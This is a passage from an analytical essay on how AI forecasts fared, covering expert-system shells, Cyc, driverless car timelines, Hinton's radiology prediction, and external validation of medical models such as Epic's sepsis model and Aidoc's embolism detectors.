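Teknowledge sold a tool for building expert systems, a commercial descendant of EMYCIN. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, a former industry analyst recalls that the company's standard demonstration used about 40 rules to choose a wine for a meal. When the analyst suggested something more serious, the company said it lacked the resources. Teknowledge knew the tool better than its customers did, so this answer should have worried them. Bobrow and colleagues wrote that suppliers sometimes overstated the power of their tools and underestimated the work of solving a real problem with them.

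According to Senator, the shells failed as a business because buyers wanted programs that already contained knowledge of their field. Collecting that knowledge was the main cost, and an empty shell left that work to the customer. Feigenbaum said much the same in 2018: "We were selling reasoning, not answers." EMYCIN had already shown that one engine could work for several subjects and that gathering the knowledge was the bottleneck.

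Of the four best-known companies selling expert-system shells, Carnegie Group was bought in 1998 and Inference in 1999. Teknowledge closed between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019. Some of their technology outlasted them. Database suppliers such as Oracle built rule processing into their products, and banks and government offices still use "business rules" to apply what is written in their manuals.

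### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

The Japanese government ran the Fifth Generation project from 1982 to 1992, then extended it by a year. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports an investment of ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and a staff of around 100 young engineers. The planners expected the major computer applications of the 1990s to involve processing knowledge, and the engineers were to develop hardware and software for them. The plan was to express knowledge as statements in formal logic and draw conclusions from them on many processors at once.

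The engineers built these machines. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, credited them with showing that logic could serve as a common basis for designing hardware and software. He was also impressed by the speed they gained from parallel processing, but thought the economic impact so far was "probably close to zero". He considered economic impact an unfair test for basic research, and wrote that the public had mistaken the project's vision of knowledge engineering for its final targets.

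Whether the project succeeded therefore depends on which statement one judges it by. It met its technical aim of building parallel machines for logic, but it did not produce the computers that industry used in the 1990s. If the public misunderstood the targets, the government was partly responsible, because it had promoted the project with the vision. Bibel himself forecast that the long-term economic impact might, and probably would, "turn out to be enormous", but more than thirty years later it has not. Current AI depends on parallel computing, but it runs neural networks on processors that owe little to Japan's logic machines.

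DARPA started Strategic Computing in 1983, partly in response to the Japanese project, and spent about $1 billion on it over the next ten years. Feigenbaum recalled that DARPA officials used the Japanese project as an "excuse" to get money for AI research they already wanted to continue. He said the DARPA program's two main aims were to promote parallel computers and to move expert systems into military use through contractors such as Boeing and Lockheed. He thought the first "didn't work out too well".

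The autonomous land vehicle never entered service, but the armed forces did get useful planning software. Fritz Kunze, whose company sold Lisp, recalled a Lisp program that planned the movement of supplies in the 1991 Gulf War. He said the government then tried for years to have it rewritten in C, a more common language, and failed. Both men had worked in the business, and neither gave figures for comparing the benefits with the billion dollars.

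### What became of the programs

Very few people went back to see what had happened to the programs. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, used a telephone survey to locate an important subset of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalogue, and gathered detailed information on each. By 1992 most of these had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving. The market had been predicted to reach $4 billion but turned out to be about a tenth of that size.

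Gill found that the main reasons so many of the programs were short-lived seemed to be managerial. Users did not accept a program, its developers left, the company could not organise its maintenance, or priorities changed. Technical or economic failure did not explain the short lifespans.

These figures have some weaknesses. A catalogue of commercial applications probably over-represents publicised systems. Abandoned programs may be harder to trace by telephone than working ones, which would put the true share still thriving below a third. People who had worked on a program also had a reason to blame management for its end. The 440 systems in the survey of publications do not contradict Gill, because companies are much more likely to publish an article when they install a system than when they stop using one.

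Even if Gill's figures are right, they are little evidence about generalisation, because a program can handle new cases well and still fall out of use. Bobrow and colleagues describe Darn, a prototype at Xerox for diagnosing faults in a computer disk unit. Repairing these disks took up 30–50% of the repair group's resources, so the program seemed well worth building. After three months, outside events interrupted the work for another three. By then Xerox had replaced the disk with a new one that had a single circuit board, which technicians could swap. The new disk made Darn unnecessary, regardless of how well it could diagnose faults in the old ones.

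Long use in one place, like PUFF's, is weak evidence too.

Some of the managerial causes Gill identified had technical roots, so they are relevant to forecasts of later progress. Losing its developers is a serious problem for a company only if nobody else can safely change the rules. Maintenance is also hard to organise when it costs a lot, and Feigenbaum put the cost for R1 at $2.7 million a year in 1987. Builders who promised that a program would keep improving were also promising that someone would pay for this work and that the right people would stay, and Gill's survey suggests that many of them were wrong about that.

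### Comparing the boom with language models

Senator, writing before the AI advances of 2026, asked whether language models would follow the same course. He proposed three ways a boom could end. In "disillusionment", the technology falls short of inflated expectations and funding disappears. In "realism", people learn its limits and use it as one component among others. In "explosion", it meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. He placed expert systems under disillusionment, hoped language models would end in realism, and called explosion "not inconceivable".

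These categories are hard to score because Senator gave no dates or probabilities, and his own account of expert systems fits two of them. Investors were disillusioned, but rule processing became an ordinary component of databases, which is what he means by realism. The same technology can fit both categories, depending on whether one looks at the companies or the methods.

His first lesson is that AI researchers should be careful about their claims. The 1984 panel suggests that this sensible advice would not have been enough. Winston, Minsky, Schank and Drew McDermott all gave warnings publicly before the AI winter, but companies kept buying. Bobrow and colleagues published their warning in a leading computing magazine in 1986, a year before Butler Cox announced its new era.

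Senator gives better evidence for a boom than for a coming bust. Eight papers at the first AAAI conference, in 1980, had "expert" or "expert system" in their titles, while 264 in 2025 mentioned large language models. Corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024, up from his estimate of about $1 billion a year for expert systems in 1985. These numbers measure enthusiasm but don't show whether it is justified. He also cites a finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. As with Gill's survey, this figure is weak evidence about what the technology can do, because a project may fail through poor management or a badly chosen task.

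The comparison with language models is weakest on the technical side. Senator attributes the disappointment with expert systems to their brittleness, their lack of common sense, their inability to learn and the cost of building and maintaining them. Much of this came from having to write every rule by hand and start again in each new domain. As he notes, language models learn from text that nobody has to turn into rules. The same model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions. Language models can still produce errors that sound very confident, and companies still have to fit them into existing software, as they did with expert systems. But the need to write rules by hand for each domain, which ruined the shell companies, is largely gone, so their collapse is a poor basis for predicting that language models will stop improving.

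## Expecting later progress to close the gap

Developers who admit that a system has a limit usually add that more work will remove it. John McDermott expected further work to fill in R1's missing rules, and he was broadly right. The machine-translation groups of the 1950s also expected further work to solve the problem of ambiguous words, but they were wrong for about half a century. The two gaps were of different kinds, though they looked much the same at the time.

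### Effort and new ideas

Armstrong and colleagues call the two kinds "grind" and "insight". Grind means putting hard work and money into a problem, with good reason to think they will be enough. A problem needs insight if solving it requires an idea that nobody has had yet. The difference is one of degree, since most projects need some of both.

It is easier to predict when a known job will be finished than when a missing idea will be found, because the job can be divided into many small tasks. Suppose it has 1,000 equal tasks, and the typical error in the estimate for each is as large as the estimate itself. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the typical error for the whole job is only about 3% (1/√1000). Errors can't cancel out this way when progress depends on a single idea. Even if we knew that researchers had a 5% chance of finding it in any year, which in practice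 nobody does, the median wait would be about 13 years, with a one in ten chance of two years or less and a one in ten chance of 45 or more.

In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues used the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. They asked how anyone would predict the date of a proof, and nobody at the time had good grounds for naming a year.

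Forecasts of effort go wrong too. Errors in estimating separate tasks cancel only if they are independent, and a builder who is too hopeful about one task is probably too hopeful about the others, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Armstrong and colleagues note that project managers are often quite good at estimating how long a project will take if they are not directly involved in it, but builders forecasting the progress of their own systems are always directly involved.

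It is harder to judge which kind of gap a developer faces. Fixing a single example, such as the box in the pen, doesn't settle the question. It is more informative to check whether each new case needs less work than the last, as with the French sentences at Georgetown. Douglas Lenat, who spent almost forty years trying to give computers common sense, proposed at the start to measure this.

### Cyc

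Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a Texas research consortium of American computer firms, to fix the brittleness that McCarthy had complained about. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) proposed writing down by hand the general knowledge that people fall back on when their specialist knowledge fails, including facts an encyclopedia takes for granted, such as that an object can't be in two places at once.

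One of their examples was a pair of sentences saying Napoleon died on St Helena and Wellington was saddened. A reader has to infer that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. To explain why the news would have reached him, the team had to record why people pass on gossip, so they entered a tree of human motives, from survival down to curiosity and self-importance.

They based their estimate of the work on a one-volume desk encyclopedia, which has about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. At one paragraph per person per day, the job would take about 150 person-years, and they gave themselves roughly a decade. This was a forecast of effort, and its arithmetic was much better than that behind Dostert's figure of a hundred rules for Russian.

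Lenat and colleagues also stated which results would count against them. In the autumn of 1985 each new article required dozens of new common-sense entries. They guessed that after a few thousand articles this would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles. If it didn't, the store of common sense would be "continuing to explode in size" and they would need another way to organise it. If they could not represent one article of each of 400 kinds after a few years, they would rethink the whole project. Very few builders of the period committed to tests this specific.

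Lenat's later forecasts were bolder.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1985: most of a desk encyclopedia entered within about ten years | The team turned to the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out |
| 1990, with R. V. Guha: on schedule for Cyc to begin learning for itself, largely by reading, by 1995 | In 1995 people were still entering the knowledge by hand |
| 1995: very high hopes for language understanding and machine learning in the next ten years | Hand entry continued |
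| 2001: 100 million assertions by 2007, about as many things as a typical person knows | About 30 million after almost forty years |
| 2001: by 2011 Cyc will have learned everything that humanity collectively knows | Did not happen |

Lenat's estimate of how much knowledge Cyc needed also kept growing. In WIRED's *CYC-O*, an interview from before 1997, the interviewer noted that it had risen from one million rules to two million and then four. Lenat answered that the team had "drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are", and that another 20 to 40 million things had to go in over the next decade. He also expected that by 1997 Cyc would understand why someone following a ball of yarn into a labyrinth might feel like Theseus.

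By 1995, a hundred person-years of work on Cyc had produced about a million hand-written assertions, Lenat's original target (Lenat, 1995, *CYC*). But if 20 million more things remained to be added, Cyc was less than 5% finished. Lenat called the precise number of assertions a red herring, and he had a fair reason. One general rule that different professions rarely overlap can replace a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons". But if the count didn't matter, outsiders had lost the easiest way to check his progress.

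The 1985 plan also depended on hiring a large group of lightly trained staff to enter knowledge, and the team warned that continued failure to use them well could be fatal to the project. Lenat and Marcus (2023) report in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that total productivity generally fell when the company tried larger teams, because the work lost coherence. A person still had to check each assertion by hand. Lenat and Marcus put the total effort at 2,000 person-years, about 13 times the 1985 estimate. The comparison is slightly unfair because the total includes work on the software that reasons with the assertions, which had grown to more than 1,100 specialised modules.

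Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the cost at $200 million and concludes that the project failed. But in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat spoke of "the doneness of Cyc" and said that most of what remained was specific to fields such as finance or oncology. Cyc had paying customers, but the head of the firm selling it explained that for each one, staff interviewed experts and read the customer's documents, then put that knowledge into Cyc. MYCIN's builders had described this same bottleneck in 1984, and Cyc was supposed to widen it. Outside Lenat's company the reception was "lukewarm", according to *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025).

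Other researchers supplied the common sense by training language models on large amounts of text. In 1995 Lenat had used Bar-Hillel's box and pen example and written that statistics about which words occur together could not resolve such cases. Another of his examples was "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", where a reader has to work out who "they" are. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi et al., 2019) reported that one such language model got about 90% of a standard set of sentences like this right. In 2016 Lenat had contrasted programs that excel at Go with programs able to hold long conversations that affect decisions about human life. Language models now hold such conversations every day, without a hand-written store of common sense.

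Lenat was right that programs would need an enormous amount of everyday knowledge, and he saw this earlier than most. His mistake was to think that people could type in enough of it for Cyc to start learning mainly by reading. Cyc passed his targets of one, two, four and ten million assertions without doing so, which left little reason to trust the target of 100 million he named in 2001. There may still have been a critical mass that Cyc never reached, but at its average rate of 15,000 assertions per person-year, going from 30 million to 100 million would take another 4,700 person-years.

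### Driverless cars

Cyc's builders had to ask for patience before they had many results. Google's self-driving cars, by contrast, had covered 300,000 miles under computer control by August 2012, with an engineer at the wheel. Carmakers and technology companies soon began giving dates for cars that would need no driver.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Sergey Brin), 2012: ordinary people will experience driverless cars within five years | 2017 | Selected residents of Phoenix rode with a safety driver from 2017; driverless rides opened to the public there in October 2020 |
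| Nissan, 2013: several commercially viable self-driving models | 2020 | Sold driver assistance only |
| Ford, 2016: a car without steering wheel or pedals in a commercial ride service | 2021 | Did not happen; Argo AI, the company developing the system for Ford, closed in 2022 |
| Tesla (Elon Musk), 2016: a car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Did not happen by then |
| General Motors, 2017: driverless taxis in dense cities, at scale | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened a small service in San Francisco in 2022; GM stopped funding it in 2024 |
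| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguar cars in the first two years of production | About 2022 | At least 3,600 cars of all types in September 2026 |
| Tesla, 2019: more than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | First public rides in June 2025, in Austin, with an employee in each car |
| Tesla, July 2025: a ride service covering about half of the US population | End of 2025 | Two metropolitan areas, still with employees in the cars |

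Of these forecasts, Musk's were the clearest and the most often wrong. Others are harder to score. Brin's came true on time if riding with a safety driver counts, and three years late if it doesn't. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, said "up to" 20,000 cars, so any smaller number would strictly be consistent with its forecast.

A self-driving car's operational design domain, or operating domain, is the set of roads and conditions in which it may drive itself. It can restrict the car to particular streets, speeds, weather and times of day. The engineering body SAE International defines a Level 4 car as one that needs no human driver inside its operating domain, and a Level 5 car as one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. A forecast of "driverless cars" that doesn't specify the domain could mean either level, and the two may arrive decades apart.

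In a talk in March 2016, Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, noted that newspapers gave dates from three to thirty years away for the cars' arrival, and said that "it's a bit of both". He expected them to arrive first in places with good weather and wide roads. Driverless rides opened to the public four and a half years later in Phoenix, which has both. A year before the talk, Urmson had also said his team was committed to making sure that his eldest son, then 11, would not need a driving licence at 16. He presumably said this to motivate people, but it would have required cars that worked almost anywhere. In 2018 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said, without giving a date, that self-driving cars would always have some constraints, and so far he has been right.

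#### Rare situations

As with R1's orders, a short test misses many rare situations, so a car can drive well for weeks and still be far from safe without a driver. Suppose there are five groups of difficult situations. The first contains ten kinds that each occur once in 10,000 miles, the second contains a hundred kinds that each occur once in 100,000 miles, and each later group likewise has ten times as many kinds, each ten times as rare. Every group then causes one problem per 1,000 miles, so a car that can't handle any of them has a problem every 200 miles. If engineers fix all 11,110 kinds in the first four groups, the car still has a problem every 1,000 miles. The remaining 100,000 kinds each occur once in 100 million miles, which is too rare for engineers to find and fix them one at a time.

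These figures are invented, and real situations probably thin out faster, but they show how a better method might help. A person can steer around a sofa on a motorway without having seen one there before. If a learned model can handle unfamiliar obstacles in general, it can deal with thousands of kinds at once.

Serious accidents are also rare, which makes progress hard to prove. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as American drivers. Those drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover the 275 million miles.

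A fleet can fail in a rare event that each car could handle alone. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said its cars were designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker, and there were so many requests at once that the cars had to wait for answers. Testing one car at one broken traffic light would not have revealed this problem.

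#### The services in late 2026

On 1 September 2026, Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Holt, 2026, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*). It was admitting people gradually because tens of thousands had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo doesn't publish its fleet size in each city, but Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, where it serves over 860 square kilometres, and more than 100 in Nashville, where it serves 155 (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Twelve of the service areas total about 3,900 square kilometres, or 0.04% of American land, though a far larger share of Americans live there.

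Waymo reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads. The company made this comparison itself. The mileage was still less than half of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure was for deaths. Serious injuries are more common, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles.

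By November 2026 Tesla was running robotaxis without an employee on board in eight cities in Texas and Florida, but still used safety supervisors around San Francisco. Its robotaxis had driven more than 3.3 million miles unsupervised by October. Tesla also sells a system that steers on nearly all American roads, as long as the owner watches and is ready to take over. Waymo offers driving without a human supervisor, but only in a narrow domain. Neither company yet sells the car Musk described in 2016, which could drive itself across the country with nobody watching.

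Tesla also misjudged what full self-driving still required. In October 2016 it said that all its new cars had the necessary hardware, which implied that only the software was unfinished. In January 2025 Musk conceded that Tesla would need to replace the computer in many cars built since then for customers who had paid for full self-driving.

Waymo's remaining gap increasingly looks like one that more effort can close. The company took about five years to expand from its first public driverless service to five metropolitan areas at the end of 2025, then added nine more cities in eight months. Each new city evidently needs less work than the last, which is what Lenat had hoped to see with encyclopedia articles. But Waymo also rebuilt much of its software around large neural networks during that time, so closing the earlier gap probably required new methods. The cities added so far are also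 mostly warm, and Denver's winters will be a harder test.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural network research, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Hinton predicted that programs would read medical images better than radiologists by 2021, or 2026 at the latest, and concluded that hospitals would need no new radiologists. That conclusion follows only if reading images is nearly the whole job and the number of images stays about the same.

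The best evidence on the first claim comes from a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the usual method, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, a program first scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

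Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using the program found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings, which are often ones that radiologists missed, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with the program and 1.76 without, but this 12% fall was not statistically significant. The medical news service ecancer reported that interim results had shown 44% less reading work for radiologists.

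These are good results, and they arrived within Hinton's ten years. The program was in use even earlier, since the women had their mammograms in 2021 and 2022 and the researchers then had to wait two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. But Hinton had predicted that programs would do better than radiologists, and the trial compared radiologists with and without a program rather than testing the program alone. It also covered one kind of image and one yes-or-no question, while a hospital radiologist may look for hundreds of conditions in many kinds of scan, and models often lose accuracy at hospitals that supplied none of their training data. Hinton was roughly right about breast screening but too early about radiology as a whole.

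The claim about jobs was wrong. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, up 48% since 2015. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to *The New York Times*. American doctors train for about five years after medical school to become radiologists, so if medical schools had followed Hinton's advice, the supply of new radiologists would have started to shrink in the early 2020s.

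Part of the explanation is that radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and teach. In a study of three hospitals that Mousa cites, they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. A program that cut the reading by 44%, as in Sweden, would therefore free about 16% of a radiologist's time (0.36 × 0.44), and a 19% rise in the number of scans would use it up again. Even this overstates the saving for the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop.

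Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Narrowing the claim is reasonable, but in 2016 he also gave advice about training people, and the forecast should be judged on that too. He knew the method better than almost anyone but had no comparable knowledge of radiologists' daily work.

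### What was missing in each case

| | What was missing | What supplied it | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Everyday knowledge, and a way to acquire it without hand entry | A new method, learning from text, in other people's programs | About 25 years after Lenat's date of 1995 |
| Driverless cars | Reliable handling of rare situations | Effort and new methods together | Three years after Brin's date in Phoenix; still missing for travel anywhere |
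| Reading mammograms | Training images, and trials with real patients | Mostly effort, with a method that existed in 2016 | Within Hinton's ten years, as an aid to radiologists |

The pattern fits Armstrong and colleagues' distinction fairly well. The forecast that depended mostly on effort was the least late, and the one that depended on a new method was the most late. But three cases are weak evidence, and they are easier to sort in hindsight. In 1985 Lenat had a count, a daily rate and a list of milestones, which made Cyc look like a problem of effort. Hinton had a method that was improving quickly and no published plan.

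The size of the domain probably mattered as much as the kind of gap. Breast screening involves one question about one type of image, and Waymo could choose which streets to start with. Lenat could not deliver an easy part of common sense first, because common sense is useful mainly when it covers whatever comes up. Urmson and Krafcik forecast better than Musk largely because they said both where and when the cars would work.

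A forecaster's own revisions are also useful evidence. Lenat's estimate of the knowledge he needed rose at least as fast as his team could enter it, and Musk repeatedly predicted driverless Teslas, usually within a year or two. When the remaining work doesn't shrink as the project progresses, the developer has probably misjudged what kind of work it is.

A developer can miss several forecasts and still reach the goal. Tesla started carrying passengers without anyone supervising from inside the car, several years later than Musk had forecast. But repeated confident forecasts score badly overall even when the last one comes true. Suppose a developer says "next year" with 90% confidence six years in a row, and is right only the sixth time. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.68. Giving every year a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, and giving each year one chance in six would have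 scored 0.14.

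## Learned systems tested outside the places where they were built

John McDermott had to guess how much knowledge R1 still lacked. The builder of a program that learns from examples can measure its accuracy by testing it on examples set aside from training, then publish the score. Because the program was not trained on these cases, the score is better evidence than Dostert had in 1954. But it is not a reliable forecast of accuracy elsewhere, and a builder or buyer who treats it as one may wrongly expect about the same accuracy at another hospital.

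### What a held-out test measures

Suppose a hospital has 100,000 chest X-rays with diagnoses. A builder might train a model on 80,000 of them and hold back the rest for testing. This internal validation detects a model that has only memorised its training examples. It can't detect whether the model's accuracy depends on something all 100,000 images share, such as the hospital's scanners, its mix of patients or its doctors' habits in writing diagnoses.

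Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Measuring its effect requires external validation, which means testing the model on data from a different place or time than the data used to build it.

Many medical models give each patient a risk score, and researchers usually judge these models by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

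Suppose three patients with pneumonia score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four patients without it score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. There are 12 ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one. The patient at 0.9 outranks all four healthy patients, the one at 0.6 outranks three, and the one at 0.4 outranks two. The sick patient ranks higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

A hospital also has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. With a threshold of 0.55, the model catches two of the three sick patients, a sensitivity of 67%, and raises no alarm for three of the four healthy ones, a specificity of 75%. If a second hospital's scanner makes paler images and every score comes out half as large, the patients are still in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.75. But the highest score is now 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the model raises no alarm for any patient.

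In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two image networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then ran them on X-rays from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. One network's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, on the eight findings that both places had labelled. With the threshold set at NIH, however, its sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42% to 0.8%, or one of Stanford's 121 cases, even though its AUC for oedema was still above 0.82. A developer could therefore have correctly forecast that the network would rank Stanford's patients almost as well as NIH's, yet badly overestimated how many oedema cases it would flag at the same threshold.

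The same network's AUC on ten findings rose from 0.829 in the NIH test to 0.893 in Hanoi. The increase probably came from more accurate labels rather than better performance. Five radiologists had agreed on each Hanoi label, while the NIH labels came from software that searched written reports, so some of the network's correct answers counted as errors in the NIH test.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

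Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the records software used by more than half of American hospitals, released a model that repeatedly estimated each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had built it on data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

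In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published their own test of Epic's sepsis model, on 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. About 12% of its alarms were for patients who had sepsis.

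Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, saying that hospitals have to tune the model before using it and that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it could not have raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.76, because the AUC covers every possible threshold.

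Both sides also cited the same 183 patients, who had sepsis and set off the alarm but had not received antibiotics in time. The researchers stressed that they made up only 7% of the sepsis cases, while Epic stressed that doctors might otherwise have missed them.

Much of the disagreement was about what the model was supposed to predict. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports Singh's explanation that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh said Epic wasn't wrong in its own analysis, but it had measured how well the model predicted the sepsis that doctors noticed, at the time they noticed it. A warning before then would be much more useful to them.

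A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients, reported in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), measured how much this timing matters. When the researchers counted the model's scores from the whole stay, it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% with only the data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, with only the data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection. Doctors order tests and antibiotics because they suspect sepsis, and the researchers think those orders carried the doctors' suspicion into the model's scores.

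This is a form of data leakage, in which a model's inputs contain information that won't be available when someone needs the prediction. The fall from 87% to 53% happened with one model in one health system, so distribution shift can't be the cause. The model's performance also varied by location. Its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine other hospitals, and was lower where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses.

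#### Epic's other models

Epic sells several such models, so it is possible to check whether its sepsis forecast was typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies and compared the results with Epic's own figures.

| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Average AUC in outside studies | Outside studies |
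|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care, or death on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Death, for planning end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| A missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

All five averages are below Epic's figures, by between 0.01 and about 0.15. Even the model in the first row, with the smallest gap, ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 across groups of patients, so its average would have been a poor forecast for some hospitals.

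Part of the drop for end-of-life care may come from which patients were tested. Two of the three outside studies covered only cancer patients and found AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73, while the third, which covered older adults in general, found 0.82. It is easier to rank a dying patient above a healthy one than to rank two people who both have advanced cancer, so a model's AUC can be lower in a new group even if it assesses each patient just as well.

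#### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022, built with a different method, which hospitals could retune on their own records. Its internal tests gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems and found AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. This time the developer's forecast was close for two of the systems and too low for the other two. The old model's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

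The new model also depended much less on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers counted only the scores it gave before the first relevant test or antibiotic order, its AUC fell by no more than 0.03.

All four health systems had retuned the model before using it, so the study can't show how well an untuned copy would work. The researchers also had to leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases. To catch 60% of the remaining cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37. At those thresholds, 74% to 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis.

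In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one.

### Radiology

*Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial image-reading programs from Aidoc on about 68,000 scans from an American health system with 17 facilities. One program looks for blood clots in the lungs on scans that doctors ordered to check for them. It found 86.8% of the clots in the health system, compared with 94.9% in the 499 cases submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The other program looks for clots on scans taken for different reasons. It found 73.5% in the health system, compared with 89.7% in its FDA submission.

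Both products raised fewer false alarms than their submissions had suggested. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms and more missed clots, so some of the gap may come from the settings. Mansuri and colleagues also could not confirm that the hospitals ran the version the FDA had cleared. On the other hand, they excluded about a quarter of the dedicated lung scans because the images were poor or the radiologist's report was inconclusive, and these scans were probably harder than average.

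The share of clots a program finds also depends on where they are. The first product found 91.2% of clots in the main and lobar arteries of the lung but only 72.9% of those in the smallest branches counted. It would find about 89% of clots at a hospital where nine in ten are in the larger arteries, but about 82% where only half are, even with the same software and scanners. The FDA summary did not give the locations of the clots in its 499 cases, so a buyer could not have made this calculation.

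Reviews that pool many studies mostly find that performance drops on outside data, though by widely varying amounts. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer After Neoadjuvant*, a review of programs that predict whether treatment before surgery has removed a tumour, found that AUCs on internal data rose slightly from 2019 to 2026 while those on external data gradually fell. With only 16 external test sets, this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring progress from internal scores. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) found that only 27 of 78 studies had tested a model at an outside centre, where the median loss of accuracy was 6.4 percentage points.

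*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* reports more mixed results. A brain-scan model scored 96.4% on its own data and 98.2% when its builders tested it at a hospital in Jammu, India. A speech model's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on outside recordings.

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found only six studies that met its criteria, with a median AUC drop of about 0.03. That median can hide a large rise in one kind of error. In one of the studies, a program for detecting neck fractures still caught 86% of them in a group of older patients, but the share of uninjured patients it wrongly flagged rose from 6% to 30%.

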